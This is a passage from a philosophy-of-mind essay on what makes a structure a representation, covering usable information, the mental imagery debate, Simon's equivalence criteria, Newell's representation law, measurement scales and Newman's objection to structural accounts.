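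The chess program CHESS might carry out the rule "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denied that CHESS represents this rule, any more than a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled, then stretch". CHESS does represent the positions of the pieces, because it stores them and can use them as premises in reasoning, but it can't use the rule that way. If CHESS runs on an ordinary computer, the text of the rule may well be on a disk, but the user of that text is the interpreter, the software that carries out the program. The same marks can therefore be a representation for the interpreter but not for the chess program it runs.

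These cases show that speed isn't enough for explicitness. The fault-finder acts on the good condition of the power supply without delay, by going on to the capacitors. But it can't report that the supply is working, or reconsider if someone unplugs it. Clark's second scale, variety of uses, measures what is missing. Steiner's isolated list of edges is a problem for that scale, but the list at least has a separate vehicle, unlike the fault-finder's information about the power supply.

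### Measuring what a limited user can predict

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this dependence on the user a mathematical form. A user sees X and has to predict Y, and V is the set of predictors the user is able to apply. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that occurred, so a probability of 1 costs nothing, ½ costs 1 bit and ¼ costs 2 bits. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach or approach when they see X, and H_V(Y | ∅) the lowest when they see nothing. The usable information is the difference:

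I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

V has to let the user ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives Claude Shannon's mutual information, which depends only on how probable each pair of X and Y values is. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information".

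The smallest parity problem shows how far present and explicit information can differ. Let A and B be the results of two fair, independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1. Let Y = A xor B, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Before seeing the coins, a user's best prediction gives each value of Y a probability of ½, with a loss of 1 bit. A user who sees both coins and can apply any predictor has no loss. So (A, B) contains 1 bit of Shannon information about Y.

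Now suppose the user can apply only logistic predictors. These compute a score from a weighted sum,

z = w₀ + w₁A + w₂B,

and give Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a high score favours 1 and a low score favours 0. Write z₀₁ for the score when A = 0 and B = 1, and so on. A good predictor would need z₀₁ and z₁₀ to be high and z₀₀ and z₁₁ to be low. But whatever the weights,

z₀₀ + z₁₁ = 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ = z₀₁ + z₁₀,

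so any gain in one case comes at the expense of another.

To see that the losses outweigh the gains, let m be the score in favour of the correct answer, which is z when Y = 1 and −z when Y = 0. By the equation above, the four values of m add up to zero, so their average is zero. The loss in each case is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This function curves upwards, so the average loss is at least the loss at m = 0, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. A logistic predictor achieves this minimum by ignoring both coins, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

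Suppose someone now supplies the product AB as a third input. The predictor can use the score z = k(−1 + 2A + 2B − 4AB), where k is any positive number:

| A | B | AB | Y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −k |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | k |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | k |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −k |

Every score now favours the correct answer, and the loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵏ) in all four cases. That is about 0.45 bits for k = 1 and 0.01 bits for k = 5. As k grows, the reduction in loss approaches 1 bit, which is the usable information in the three inputs together.

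The same argument applies to longer strings. A logistic predictor gets no usable information about parity from the eight digits of a random byte, while a user with the 256-row table gets the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that the amount of usable information depends on both the predictor and the representation. Researchers use this when they train simple predictors, called linear probes, on the internal activity of neural networks.

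### How processing creates usable information

The product AB is a function of the coins A and B, so it contains no information about Y that they don't. This follows from the data processing inequality in Shannon's theory, which states that I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t. Usable information doesn't obey this inequality because it limits which predictors are allowed. Suppose a predictor f works well on the processed input t(X). Then applying t followed by f predicts Y equally well from X. Shannon's measure allows every predictor, including this combination, so applying t in advance adds nothing. But a limited set V may contain f without containing the combination. For example, no logistic predictor can multiply its inputs, so computing AB in advance provides an input that the predictor couldn't have produced itself.

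Xu and colleagues use this to explain why machine learning benefits from extracting features. The pixels of a photograph contain at least as much Shannon information about what it shows as any features a program computes from them, but a simple predictor may do much better with the features. Marr's stages of vision also fit this description, as does Herbert Simon's idea that representations with the same information can make different operations fast.

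Usable information can differ by direction, whereas Shannon's mutual information is the same both ways. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but most cryptographers think finding the primes from their product is very hard for ordinary computers. If V contains only reasonably fast procedures, the primes provide far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

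### What an encrypted file is about

With RSA encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a public key, but decrypting it in a practical amount of time takes a private key. Given the public key and unlimited computing time, one could recover the plain text from the encrypted text. Xu and colleagues point out that the two texts therefore have the same Shannon information about anything we might want to predict. But the encrypted text has almost no usable information for a person or language-processing program without the private key, and decrypting it creates usable information.

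If the hospital encrypted its patient's record this way and lost the private key, the file would still contain all the Shannon information, but the usable information, which measures access, would drop.

With a one-time pad, by contrast, the clerk encrypts a single digit M by picking a random key digit K and storing C = M xor K. Decryption computes M = C xor K, so C and K correspond to the two coins. C alone has no Shannon information about M, because both values of M were equally likely to produce it. C and K together have 1 bit, though a logistic predictor can't use it. When the hospital loses this key, it loses information as well as access. The file determines the record only together with the key, much as Cummins's directions determine an address only together with the streets.

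Without its key, then, the one-time pad file has no information about the patient's diagnosis for any user, however powerful. If the file is still about the patient, that can't be because of its Shannon information or its usable information, so a defender of the claim about content has to appeal to the fact that the clerk encrypted that record.

Usable information can't determine what a structure represents, because we have to choose Y, the variable to be predicted, before we can apply the formula. The length of an encrypted file might help a predictor estimate how long a patient stayed in hospital, but it doesn't follow that the file's length represents anything about the stay.

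The measure can give false records a full score, so its treatment of errors does not establish what a record represents. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* also describes a version for single cases, which is negative when a predictor would have done better to ignore its input. Suppose half a hospital's patients have blood type A and half have type O, and 99 per cent of the records are correct. The best predictor gives the recorded type a probability of 0.99. On a wrong record it loses about 6.6 bits, where a plain guess would have lost 1, so that record scores about −5.6. Here the negative scores pick out the false records. But if a software fault swapped A and O so that every record was false, a predictor could learn to reverse them, and every record would score a full bit.

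## Is the form of a representation anything more than the operations it makes fast?

Access is how easily a user can get information out of a structure. In the 1970s, psychologists tried to use evidence about access to settle whether the mind stores some things as images, which is a question about form.

### Turning objects in the mind

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing depicted ten cubes joined face to face in an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, usually from different angles. In the other half, the objects were mirror images that no rotation could make match. The mirror images kept participants from telling the objects apart by a feature that only one of them had. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

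For the "same" pairs, the difference in angle ran from 0° to 180° in steps of 20°. People took about 1 second at 0° and between 4 and 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the person, and the times rose in a nearly straight line in between. In half of these pairs, one drawing was the other turned on the page. In the rest, the object had turned in depth, which changes the lengths and angles of the lines in the drawing, but people took no longer on these pairs. Participants said they imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, and that they could do so only up to a certain speed, which Shepard and Metzler put at roughly 60° a second on average. Knowing the axis and direction of the turn in advance cut the times by no more than 20 per cent, so people probably spent most of the time on the turning itself.

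Many psychologists took these times as evidence for mental images, because turning an image at a steady speed takes time proportional to the angle. If the mind instead stored each object as a description, such as "three cubes in a row, then a right-angled bend", the description would be the same from every angle, so comparing two of them should take no longer at 160° than at 20°. Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, quotes the psychologist Attneave, who had no idea how anybody could explain the results without "an analogue representational medium", one in which the representation passes continuously through the intermediate positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the findings also seemed to count against the idea that the mind works like a digital computer.

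The argument that followed became known as the imagery debate. Stephen Kosslyn defended images, which he modelled as arrays of points. Zenon Pylyshyn thought descriptions built from concepts could explain the same data. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, points out that the main opponents agreed that thinking consists in manipulating symbols, and that a computer can store either an array of points or a list of sentences. They disagreed about form, but neither side had a clear account of what it means for a representation to have one form rather than another.

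### Same information, different work

Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first artificial intelligence programs with Allen Newell, tried to provide one in *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978). Any description of a representation is itself in some representation, so he proposed comparing representations with one another. Two representations are informationally equivalent if one can construct each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if one can extract the same information from each with about the same amount of computation. A looser version of the second definition allows the amounts to differ by a constant factor, so a fast computer and a slow one of the same design still count as equivalent. Marr's three notations for thirty-seven are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent for someone using them to multiply.

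Simon's own example was a rectangle ABCD, twice as wide as it is high, with E the midpoint of the top side AB and F the midpoint of the bottom side CD. Do the lines EF and AC cross inside the rectangle? One could write the facts as sentences and prove the answer from the axioms of geometry, which is laborious. One could also use coordinates, with D at (0, 0) and B at (2, 1). Then EF is the line x = 1 and AC is the line y = 1 − x/2, so they cross at (1, ½), which is inside. Or one could draw the figure and look. All three methods start from the same information, but for most people looking is by far the easiest.

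Simon held that defining a representation means specifying one or more data types, such as lists or arrays, and the primitive or "fast" operations on them. A list, for example, needs an operation that takes an item and finds the next one. The items can be stored apart in the computer's memory. A program could store X at address 17, the number 25 at address 18 and Y at address 25, using the number after each item as the address of the next. It would then get from X to Y in the same way wherever Y was stored.

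If the form of a representation is only the set of operations it makes fast, psychologists can discover the form of a mental representation by finding out which tasks are easy. Simon tried this informally with the rectangle. He asked people to imagine it, without a drawing, and to add a line from B to F, which crosses AC at H. He then asked them to mark J, the midpoint of BF, and say whether JH was longer or shorter than HF. Most people correctly said shorter, but fewer than half could say that HF was twice as long as JH. Simon concluded that mental images hold much less information than photographs.

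He also thought that a network of labelled links could store most of what people hold in such images, though finding where imagined lines cross might require a separate "mind's eye". His account is a very strong version of the claim about form, because it counts a network as an image if it makes the right operations fast. Nothing in the head has to look like a rectangle.

### Student files and their index

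Programmers were working on a similar idea. Waszek quotes a 1974 paper by the computer scientists Barbara Liskov and Stephen Zilles, in which an abstract data type is a class of objects "completely characterized by the operations available on those objects". For example, a queue of outgoing emails has one operation that adds a message at the back and another that removes the message at the front, so messages leave in the order they arrived. One program might keep the messages side by side in memory, while another scatters them and stores the address of the next message with each. Software that uses only the two operations gets the same results from both, so a programmer can change the storage without rewriting that software.

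Simon had to include speed in his definition, though Liskov and Zilles left it out of theirs. If two stores are informationally equivalent, someone can answer the same questions from either, converting one into the other first if necessary. The stores then differ only in how quickly they let someone answer.

Waszek illustrates the point with a university that keeps its student files on paper in a basement. At first the archivists shelve the files by student number. Finding a file by its number is quick however many students there are, but when a student forgets the number, the archivists have to go through the files one by one. A new administration therefore asks for files in alphabetical order. The archivists don't want to move everything, so they leave the shelves alone and make an alphabetical index that gives the number for each name. For a university with 20,000 students, the work would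 be roughly as follows:

| Request | Shelves in number order | Shelves in name order | Number order with a name index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a file by number | Go straight to it | Check up to 20,000 files | Go straight to it |
| Find a file by name | Check up to 20,000 files | Compare up to 15 names | Compare up to 15 names, then go straight to the file |
| Add a new student | Put the file at the end | Make room among the files | Put the file at the end and make room in the index |

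(Fifteen comparisons are enough because each one can halve the part of the alphabet that is left.)

The administrators upstairs ask for files only by name, and they get them equally fast whether the archivists have reshelved the files alphabetically or made an index. Waszek says that archivists who make the index have implemented an alphabetical system on the physical basis of a numerical one. But a registrar who sometimes asks by number would notice a difference, because requests by number stay fast with the index but become slow if the files are shelved alphabetically. So on Simon's account, the basement with its index has the same form as alphabetical shelves for the administrators but not for the registrar.

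One might object that the files are in number order whatever anyone asks for. Simon himself often wrote as though a representation included such an organisation as well as its fast operations. Waszek argues that this addition is either redundant or too specific. In a drawing of the email queue, for example, an arrow might run from each message to the next. If the arrow means that finding the next message is fast, it only describes an operation. If it means that the order is explicit, that is also a matter of speed under Kirsh's test of constant-time access. The arrow could instead mean that each message is stored with the memory address of the next, but that applies only to machines with addresses, and Simon wanted one definition to cover computers, minds and diagrams on paper.

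### Anderson's mimic

The archivists' index makes one store behave like another. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, the psychologist John Anderson (1978) argued that one theory of the mind can nearly always be made to predict the same behaviour as another in a similar way. He concluded that we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether people think in images or in propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false.

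In Anderson's scheme, a theory has three processes: E encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, T transforms that representation, and D decodes the result into a response. The whole system computes D∘T∘E, where g∘h means "apply h, then g".

Now let f be a function that recodes every internal representation into another format, with a different result for each, and let f⁻¹ be the function that reverses it. A rival theory can then use

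E* = f∘E,  T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹,  D* = D∘f⁻¹.

Its behaviour is

D*∘T*∘E* = (D∘f⁻¹)∘(f∘T∘f⁻¹)∘(f∘E) = D∘T∘E,

because wherever f⁻¹ follows f they cancel out. So the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. They also match step by step. If the original theory applies T five times, the rival applies T* five times, and after each step its internal state is f of the original's state. If every T* takes as long as the corresponding T, the rival predicts the same response times too.

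Suppose two clerks hear multiplication problems and speak the answers. One works in Arabic numerals. The other keeps everything in Roman numerals, but to multiply XXXVII by XXVI she converts them to 37 and 26, multiplies, and converts 962 into CMLXII. The clerks give the same answers, but we might be able to tell them apart by their speed, since converting takes time. Anderson replied that we can suppose the rival's basic steps are faster, and that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out.

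Another difficulty is that the Roman clerk has Arabic numerals in front of her in the middle of every multiplication. Likewise, a theory in which people applied f⁻¹, T and f in turn would have them form an image at every step, so it could hardly show that people do without images. But the formula for T* specifies only the input and output, and Anderson argued that there is usually a more direct way to get the same result.

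In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter, such as R, and judge whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. An image theory might represent the letter as a grid of 0s and 1s, which is turned in small steps until the letter is upright and then compared with a stored R. The rival theory represents the letter as a list of propositions about its orientation and about its line segments, their lengths and the angles between them. Turning the letter then only requires changing the numbers that give its orientation. If the letter starts at 120° and each step is 10°, both theories predict 12 steps.

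Anderson argued that the image theory has to assume that turning is gradual, since a computer can turn a grid through 180° in as few operations as it takes to turn it through 1°. The assumption is therefore no more arbitrary in a program that changes an orientation by 10° at a time when it could simply set it to zero. This seems to me the most damaging part of his case against inferring images from response times, because the straight line that Shepard and Metzler found supports a gradual process, whichever format the process works on.

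Later programs support his view. Flint (1983) described an algorithm for many simple processors with limited communication between them, whose computing time also increases linearly with the angle of rotation. Peebles, in *Modelling mental imagery in the ACT-R cognitive architecture*, closely fitted human rotation times by adding spatial transformations to an existing computer model of the mind. *Continuous Processing with Symbolic Memory Representations* describes a symbolic model that rotates an object in discrete steps. The model predicts longer times for larger rotations, but it accounts less well for evidence that people's representations pass through the orientations in between.

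Anderson agreed with those who find the difference between two theories almost meaningless if their operations correspond step for step. His argument therefore counts against both Kosslyn and Pylyshyn, but it suits anyone who thinks that form is nothing more than operations.

### What time and complexity can settle

Anderson's proof works only if an invertible function f relates the states of the rival theories. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, listed the belief that such a function exists as one of five fallacies in Anderson's argument. For instance, the proposition that a star is above a cross doesn't record how far above it is, so nobody could reconstruct a particular picture from it. Hayes-Roth held that such differences between representations can cause qualitative differences in performance.

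Anderson could add more propositions, since he assumed that they can capture all the information in a picture. *Mapping The Mind* disputes a general version of this assumption, on the ground that if a logic can express complete knowledge of some subject, some truths about that subject have no finite proof in that logic. But this is a limit on what one can deduce from propositions. For a finite grid of black and white dots, a list with one proposition for each dot preserves all the information, and f exists.

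Pylyshyn accepted that one can always adjust a process to make up for a change in the representation, but he argued that a mechanism invented to explain one experiment has to work for other experiments too. Physicists could also define mass oddly, adjust force to compensate, and still make correct predictions in a narrow area, but their theory would be less general. He thought psychology was no worse off than other sciences in this respect.

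Pylyshyn also thought that a theory must do more than match responses and response times. In *Rules and Representations* (Pylyshyn, 1988), he called theories weakly equivalent if they describe different mechanisms with the same input and output. Suppose one theory of mental rotation describes a mechanism that calculates its response time from an equation, say 1 second plus 1 second for every 60°, and waits that long before answering. Another describes a mechanism that takes longer for larger angles because it goes through more steps. Pylyshyn expected any psychologist to prefer the second theory, in which response times reflect the number of operations. Strong equivalence requires the same steps as well as the same behaviour.

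Complexity theory, which studies how the resources a computation needs grow with the size of the problem, supports this demand to some extent. Suppose that for a representation with n parts, T always takes one step, while f and f⁻¹ each take n steps. A mimic that converts back and forth then needs 2n + 1 steps for each step of the original. To keep up, its steps would have to be 21 times as fast when n is 10 and 2,001 times as fast when n is 1,000, so no fixed increase in speed is enough for every size. The two would therefore still be computationally different under Simon's looser definition, which ignores constant factors.

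This rules out one mimic, but a more sophisticated one may keep up, as the archivists did with their index. To rule out every mimic, we would have to know which operations are primitive in the brain and how long each takes. Pylyshyn, in *What has language to do with perception* (1978), therefore asked theorists to separate the fixed architecture of the mind from the methods and knowledge people bring to particular tasks, and to justify each part with independent evidence.

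Pylyshyn tried to do this with experiments on rotation. Participants turned a figure mentally and judged whether a second figure was part of it. If people turn a whole image first and then inspect it, a harder comparison should add the same delay at every angle. The response time should be a + bθ, where θ is the angle and only a depends on the comparison. Pylyshyn found that b varied too. The apparent speed of rotation depended on practice, the figure and the part people were looking for. It was higher when that part was "good", which roughly means that it stood out as a unit.

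He concluded that rotating a whole image is not a primitive operation. The result is weaker evidence about the form of the representation, because someone who believes in mental images could say that people rotate them piece by piece.

Anderson allowed that differences in efficiency might show that the mind uses several codes, though not what each of them is like. The programming language LISP originally stored everything in lists. A later version, INTERLISP, added arrays and strings because programs that used lists for those jobs were very inefficient. Anderson found it plausible that evolution had similarly given people separate codes for spatial, verbal and abstract information. If people compared complicated pictures as fast as simple ones, but slowed down for complicated sentences, a single-code theory would imply that the mind processes sentences less efficiently than it could, for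 no reason.

Once we know how long each basic operation takes, we can use response times to distinguish some theories that Anderson's proof treats alike. But response times only show which operations are fast, and don't reveal any further difference in form between theories with the same operations and speeds.

### Pulleys and angles

Simon later applied his definitions to diagrams on paper in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), which he wrote with Jill Larkin, a psychologist who specialised in science education. Waszek examines the article's two computer simulations.

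In one problem, a weight W1 hangs from a rope that runs over pulley A, and the rope's other end helps hold up a weight W2. Pulley A hangs from a longer rope, which runs over pulley B and under pulley C, and C supports the rest of W2. If W1 is 1 unit, the rope over A carries 1 on each side, so A pulls on the longer rope with a force of 1 + 1 = 2. The longer rope carries 2 throughout and pulls up on both sides of C with a total force of 2 + 2 = 4. W2 is therefore 1 + 4 = 5 units.

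Larkin and Simon first gave a program the problem as a list of statements, such as that W1 hangs from a certain rope, together with rules such as the one about equal tension. A simple program tries every rule on every combination of statements, and may go through the whole list several times before it finds a rule that applies. For the "diagram", they put everything about pulley A in one memory slot and linked it to the slots for the three ropes that touch A. After each deduction, the program searches only the linked slots for its next step. Larkin and Simon thought that people use a diagram in the same way, moving from each part to the parts connected to it.

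The other problem, from geometry, mentions only points and lines, but the theorems that solve it are about segments, angles and triangles. Anyone with some schooling sees these in the diagram at once, while Larkin and Simon's program had to find them by a long search. Larkin and Simon put the results into a "perceptually enhanced" data structure and used it to represent the diagram. They didn't count the computation spent on the search, because a person looking at the diagram gets these elements "for free".

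Waszek remarks that this might look like cheating. It makes sense if a representation is a black box known only by its fast operations, because then it doesn't matter how the angles got there. But then the data structure resembles the diagram only in those operations. In the pulley problem, a table that listed the neighbours of each part would do the same job as the linked slots. So for someone who uses the diagram only to look up neighbours, the diagram and the table are the same representation in Simon's sense, although nobody would normally call them that. The diagram also has uses that the slots don't capture, such as finding the lowest weight or noticing a symmetry.

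Waszek concludes that Larkin and Simon compared a diagram that people use in a particular way with sentences that a program uses in a particular way, rather than a diagram with sentences as such.

### One diagram, two readers

The geometry problem tests this conclusion. A line crossing two parallel lines makes eight angles, which form 28 pairs. Only two of these are pairs of alternate interior angles, which lie between the parallels, at different crossings and on opposite sides of the crossing line, and are equal. People with a lot of training in geometry see these pairs immediately, whereas a novice who has just learned the definition may have to check one pair after another. Larkin and Simon doubted that the pairs are obvious to everyone, so they left them out of the enhanced structure and made the program find them by reasoning, in effect modelling the diagram as a novice sees it.

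If fast operations define a representation, the novice and the expert have different representations even when they look at the same diagram. And if the novice practises for a month, the diagram oddly acquires a new form although the marks on the paper stay the same. Simon could answer that the change is in the mental representation the reader builds from the diagram, which now includes pairs of angles as ready-made parts. This is a reasonable description of learning, but it no longer defines the form of the diagram itself.

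For Waszek, a diagram in the ordinary sense is an artefact that belongs to a system of representation, with conventions about which marks count and what they mean. These conventions are the same for the novice and the expert. Simon's definition captures the role a diagram plays in solving a problem, and one diagram can play several roles. The claim about form is therefore plausible for roles, and for mental representations that psychologists can study only through behaviour, but much less plausible for diagrams, lists and sentences on paper.

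A defender might try to save the view by counting the operations that people could learn to perform quickly. Perhaps no amount of practice would let anyone find a crossing point as fast from sentences as from a drawing. Waszek grants this may be so, but points out that we would need a general account of which patterns human vision can learn to recognise efficiently, and nobody has one. Form would also still be relative to a kind of user, such as people with normal sight, if not to an individual reader.

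Even a complete list of the operations a structure makes fast wouldn't determine what it represents, just as arithmetic on a byte doesn't determine whether it stands for metres or euros. Pylyshyn made a similar point about a program that converses in English but has no senses. Someone could replace the words in its vocabulary so that it talked just as intelligently about a different topic, without changing what it did with its internal symbols.

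## Can a match in structure fix what is represented without any operations?

If fast operations can't determine what a structure is about, people who reject the claim about content can suggest that it represents whatever it matches in the world. On this view, the dead surveyor's map is about Chicago even if nobody ever opens the safe.

### Palmer's two worlds

The psychologist Stephen Palmer (1978), in *Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, described representation as a relation between two "worlds", either of which can be very small. Suppose someone records the heights of Ann, Ben and Cal by drawing a line for each of them. As the lecture notes *Approaches to Cognitive Science* summarise Palmer's account, we have to specify five things:

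- the represented world (the three people)
- the representing world (the three lines)
- the aspects of the represented world that we are modelling (the people's heights, and who is taller than whom)
- the aspects of the representing world that do the modelling (the lengths of the lines, and which is longer than which)
- the correspondence between the two worlds, which pairs each line with a person and "longer than" with "taller than".

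The people's ages and the colour of the ink don't matter. Sentences such as "Ann is taller than Ben" could also represent the same heights, and so could numbers, with "greater than" in place of "longer than".

Palmer noticed that the medium sometimes guarantees part of the match in structure. If Ann's line is longer than Ben's and Ben's is longer than Cal's, then Ann's must be longer than Cal's, just as Ann must be taller than Cal. Palmer called this an intrinsic representation, because "longer than" and "taller than" have the same logic by their nature. Drawing a dot for each person, with an arrow from each taller person to each shorter one, would instead give an extrinsic representation. Arrows can run in a circle, which would make Ann taller than Ben, Ben taller than Cal and Cal taller than Ann, so whoever draws them has to follow a rule that prevents it.

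Three lines on paper may differ in length, thickness and position. Palmer also held that the processes that operate on the lines determine which of these relations represent anything. The lengths carry information about people's heights in a system that compares lengths, but not in one that can compare only thickness, however well the lengths match the heights.

This makes the relevant relations among the lines depend on operations, but not the relevant relations among the people. If Ann is also the oldest and Cal the youngest, the lines match their ages as well as their heights, and comparing lengths won't show which of the two the lines are about. On Palmer's account, somebody has to specify that the lines model heights. A psychologist comparing notations can specify this, but a theory of content has to explain what makes it true that the lines model heights.

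### When the world changes

In *Dimensions of Representation* (1975), the artificial intelligence researcher Daniel Bobrow had already asked for a match that holds when the world changes. He started with a single moment, when a program has a record of a cup of coffee on a table and someone can find the cup by either looking at the table or querying the program. If somebody then pushes the cup over the edge, the program needs an operation that updates its record to show that the cup has moved, the table hasn't, and the coffee is neither on the table nor in the cup. An operation that changed only the cup's position would leave the record of the coffee out of date.

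Bobrow also described the opposite problem, in which a program can do things to its record that nobody could do in the world. In one of his examples, a program represents a scene on a grid by linking one point to a list of an object's features, such as "square, size 4, black". The program can move the object by changing that one link, but the grid doesn't show how far each object extends. The program can therefore put two squares at neighbouring points with no indication that real squares of that size would overlap.

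In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Allen Newell expressed Bobrow's requirement as an equation, which he called the representation law. Let X be a situation, T a change in the world, and t the internal operation that stands for T. Then

decode(t(encode(X))) = T(X).

In other words, if a system encodes a situation, applies the internal operation and decodes the result, it should get what the real change would have produced. This is useful because the system can find out what would happen without making it happen. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel, whom Piantadosi (2020) quotes in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, calls a mental representation a "functioning isomorphism" between processes in the brain and an aspect of the world that matters for behaviour. (An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing that preserves the relevant relations in both directions.)

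The equation would also hold if a program stored X, did nothing to it, and left the decoder to work out T(X). We can rule this out by requiring that decode(encode(X)) = X, so that the decoder returns X when the program has not changed the stored record.

Some encodings allow no suitable t. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) shows that one exists exactly when situations that share a code before the change still share a code after it. For example, suppose a device stores only the last digit of a car's mileage. Mileages of 4 and 14 both have the code 4, and one mile later both have the code 5, so the device can update its code by adding 1 and dropping any carry. But halving the mileages gives 2 and 7, and no operation on the stored 4 can produce both.

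Sun therefore distinguishes reading a property from working out how it changes. If a file records a picture's width but not its height, we can read the width from it, but we can't work out the new width after someone turns the picture on its side. In trained vision networks, Sun found operations on the internal activity that imitate a change in an object's hue. These operations predicted the activity that a recoloured image would produce with a relative error of 0.17 to 0.40 per cent.

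### One movement, two sums

A slide rule satisfies Newell's law with nothing but two strips of wood. The mark for a number x lies at a distance log₁₀ x from the left end, counting the whole scale from 1 to 10 as one unit of length. The logarithm log₁₀ x is the power of ten that gives x, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log₁₀(xy) = log₁₀ x + log₁₀ y.

To multiply 2 by 3, the user slides the upper strip until its 1 is above the 2 on the lower strip, then reads the number below the upper strip's 3. The lengths for 2 and 3 are 0.301 and 0.477, which add up to 0.778, where the lower strip has its mark for 6.

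A user can slide two ordinary rulers, numbered evenly from 0, in the same way as the scales of a slide rule. Sliding the upper ruler's 0 to the lower ruler's 2 and reading below the upper 3 gives 5. The operation joins two lengths end to end in both cases, but it represents multiplication on the slide rule and addition on the rulers. The difference lies in the encoding and decoding, which here means the numbers marked on the wood. The slide rule itself can do either calculation, since someone who ignored its numbers and measured the lengths would find that it had added 0.301 to 0.477.

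Knowing that the slide rule multiplies doesn't settle which numbers its marks stand for. Suppose someone replaces every number on it with its square. The position that showed 2 × 3 = 6 now shows 4 × 9 = 36, which is also correct, and many real slide rules have such a scale. Any other power would work too, since xᵏ × yᵏ = (xy)ᵏ. Squaring fails for addition, though, because it turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 4 + 9 = 25. Doubling every number, as with the bytes in the first section, works for addition but not for multiplication. Requiring more operations to come out right leaves fewer possible readings, so neither relabelling works for a device that has to both add and multiply.

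### Twice as hot

Measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent quantities, approaches the same question by starting with relations among the things measured and then establishing which features of the numbers reflect those relations.

Joining rods end to end corresponds to adding the numbers that measure their lengths. A 20 cm rod is twice as long as a 10 cm rod because two of the short ones, laid end to end, reach exactly as far as the long one. If we measure in inches, both numbers change but one is still twice the other.

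Water at 20°C is not twice as hot as water at 10°C. In Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68° and 50°, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. Ratios of temperatures change from one scale to the other because the scales have different zero points as well as different units (F = 1.8C + 32). Comparisons between differences stay the same, so the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both are 18 degrees. There is also no simple way of joining temperatures that corresponds to adding the numbers, since pouring one cup of water at 10°C into another just gives more water at 10°C.

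A computer that stores 20 and 10 can still divide one by the other and print 2. The division is a valid operation on the numerals, but nothing about the water corresponds to the result. Bobrow's program similarly put two squares where only one would fit. This is a problem for any simple version of the claim about content, on which a structure represents whatever its user's operations can derive from it. What the numerals represent about the water also depends on which relations in the world they preserve.

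Physicists can compare temperatures as ratios by measuring from absolute zero. On that scale the two temperatures are about 293 and 283 kelvins, so the first is about 3.5 per cent higher. Physicists can do this because of facts about heat that were true before anyone had a thermometer.

The lecture notes on Palmer give object A the number 15 and object B the number 4 to show that A is taller. If the numbers represent only which object is taller, 2 and 1 would work equally well, and it would be a mistake to conclude that A is nearly four times as tall as B.

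### Newman's objection

In these examples, we already knew which relation in the world we were interested in. The mathematician Max Newman showed what goes wrong if we don't specify the relation in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He was criticizing Bertrand Russell's view that we know nothing about the unperceived world except its structure.

According to Newman, two systems have the same structure when their members can be paired one-to-one so that a relation holds in one system exactly where a corresponding relation holds in the other. For example, in a group of four people, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pair is acquainted. Someone can map this group by putting four dots on a circle and joining neighbouring dots with lines. The map has the same structure as the group, even though dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like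 acquaintance.

We can pair a spoon, the Moon, Napoleon and Lake Michigan with the dots on the map, one to each dot, in any order, and say that two of them "glink" if a line joins their dots. The map then has the same structure as these four things under the relation of glinking. We didn't need to discover anything about the four things, because we defined glinking by copying the map's pattern of lines.

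The method is completely general. *Is Structure Not Enough* defines a structure as a set U together with relations R₁, …, Rₘ on its members. Let V be any other set with the same number of members, and pair the two sets off. For each relation R on U, define a relation R′ on V that holds among some members of V exactly when R holds among their partners in U. The two structures then match by construction. (Anderson translated one theory of imagery into another in much the same way.)

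So if we learn only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we learn almost nothing except how many things there are. Newman concluded that important statements about structure concern "a given, definite, relation". Once we specify that the relation is acquaintance, the map can be wrong, for example by having a fifth line.

Many philosophers think Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928, though Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018) that the published text is missing a crucial "not". Either way, the objection applies to representation as well as knowledge. If a map represents everything it matches under some relation, the surveyor's map represents Chicago, Boston, and any big enough heap of sand. Hilary Putnam later used a related argument to claim that ordinary objects carry out every computation of a certain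 kind.

This confirms Millikan's worry about unread maps. One could answer it by excluding relations like glinking without bringing in a user.

### Keeping only natural relations

The philosopher David Lewis held that some relations are natural and others are gerrymandered. Being heavier than something is a real way for things to be related, while glinking is just a list of pairs. *Structural Representation Again* (2013), a post on a mathematical philosophy blog, uses this distinction to define Lewis-representation. A structure Lewis-represents the world if and only if it represents the world relative to some natural relations. Newman's objection doesn't obviously apply, because there are far fewer natural relations than relations overall.

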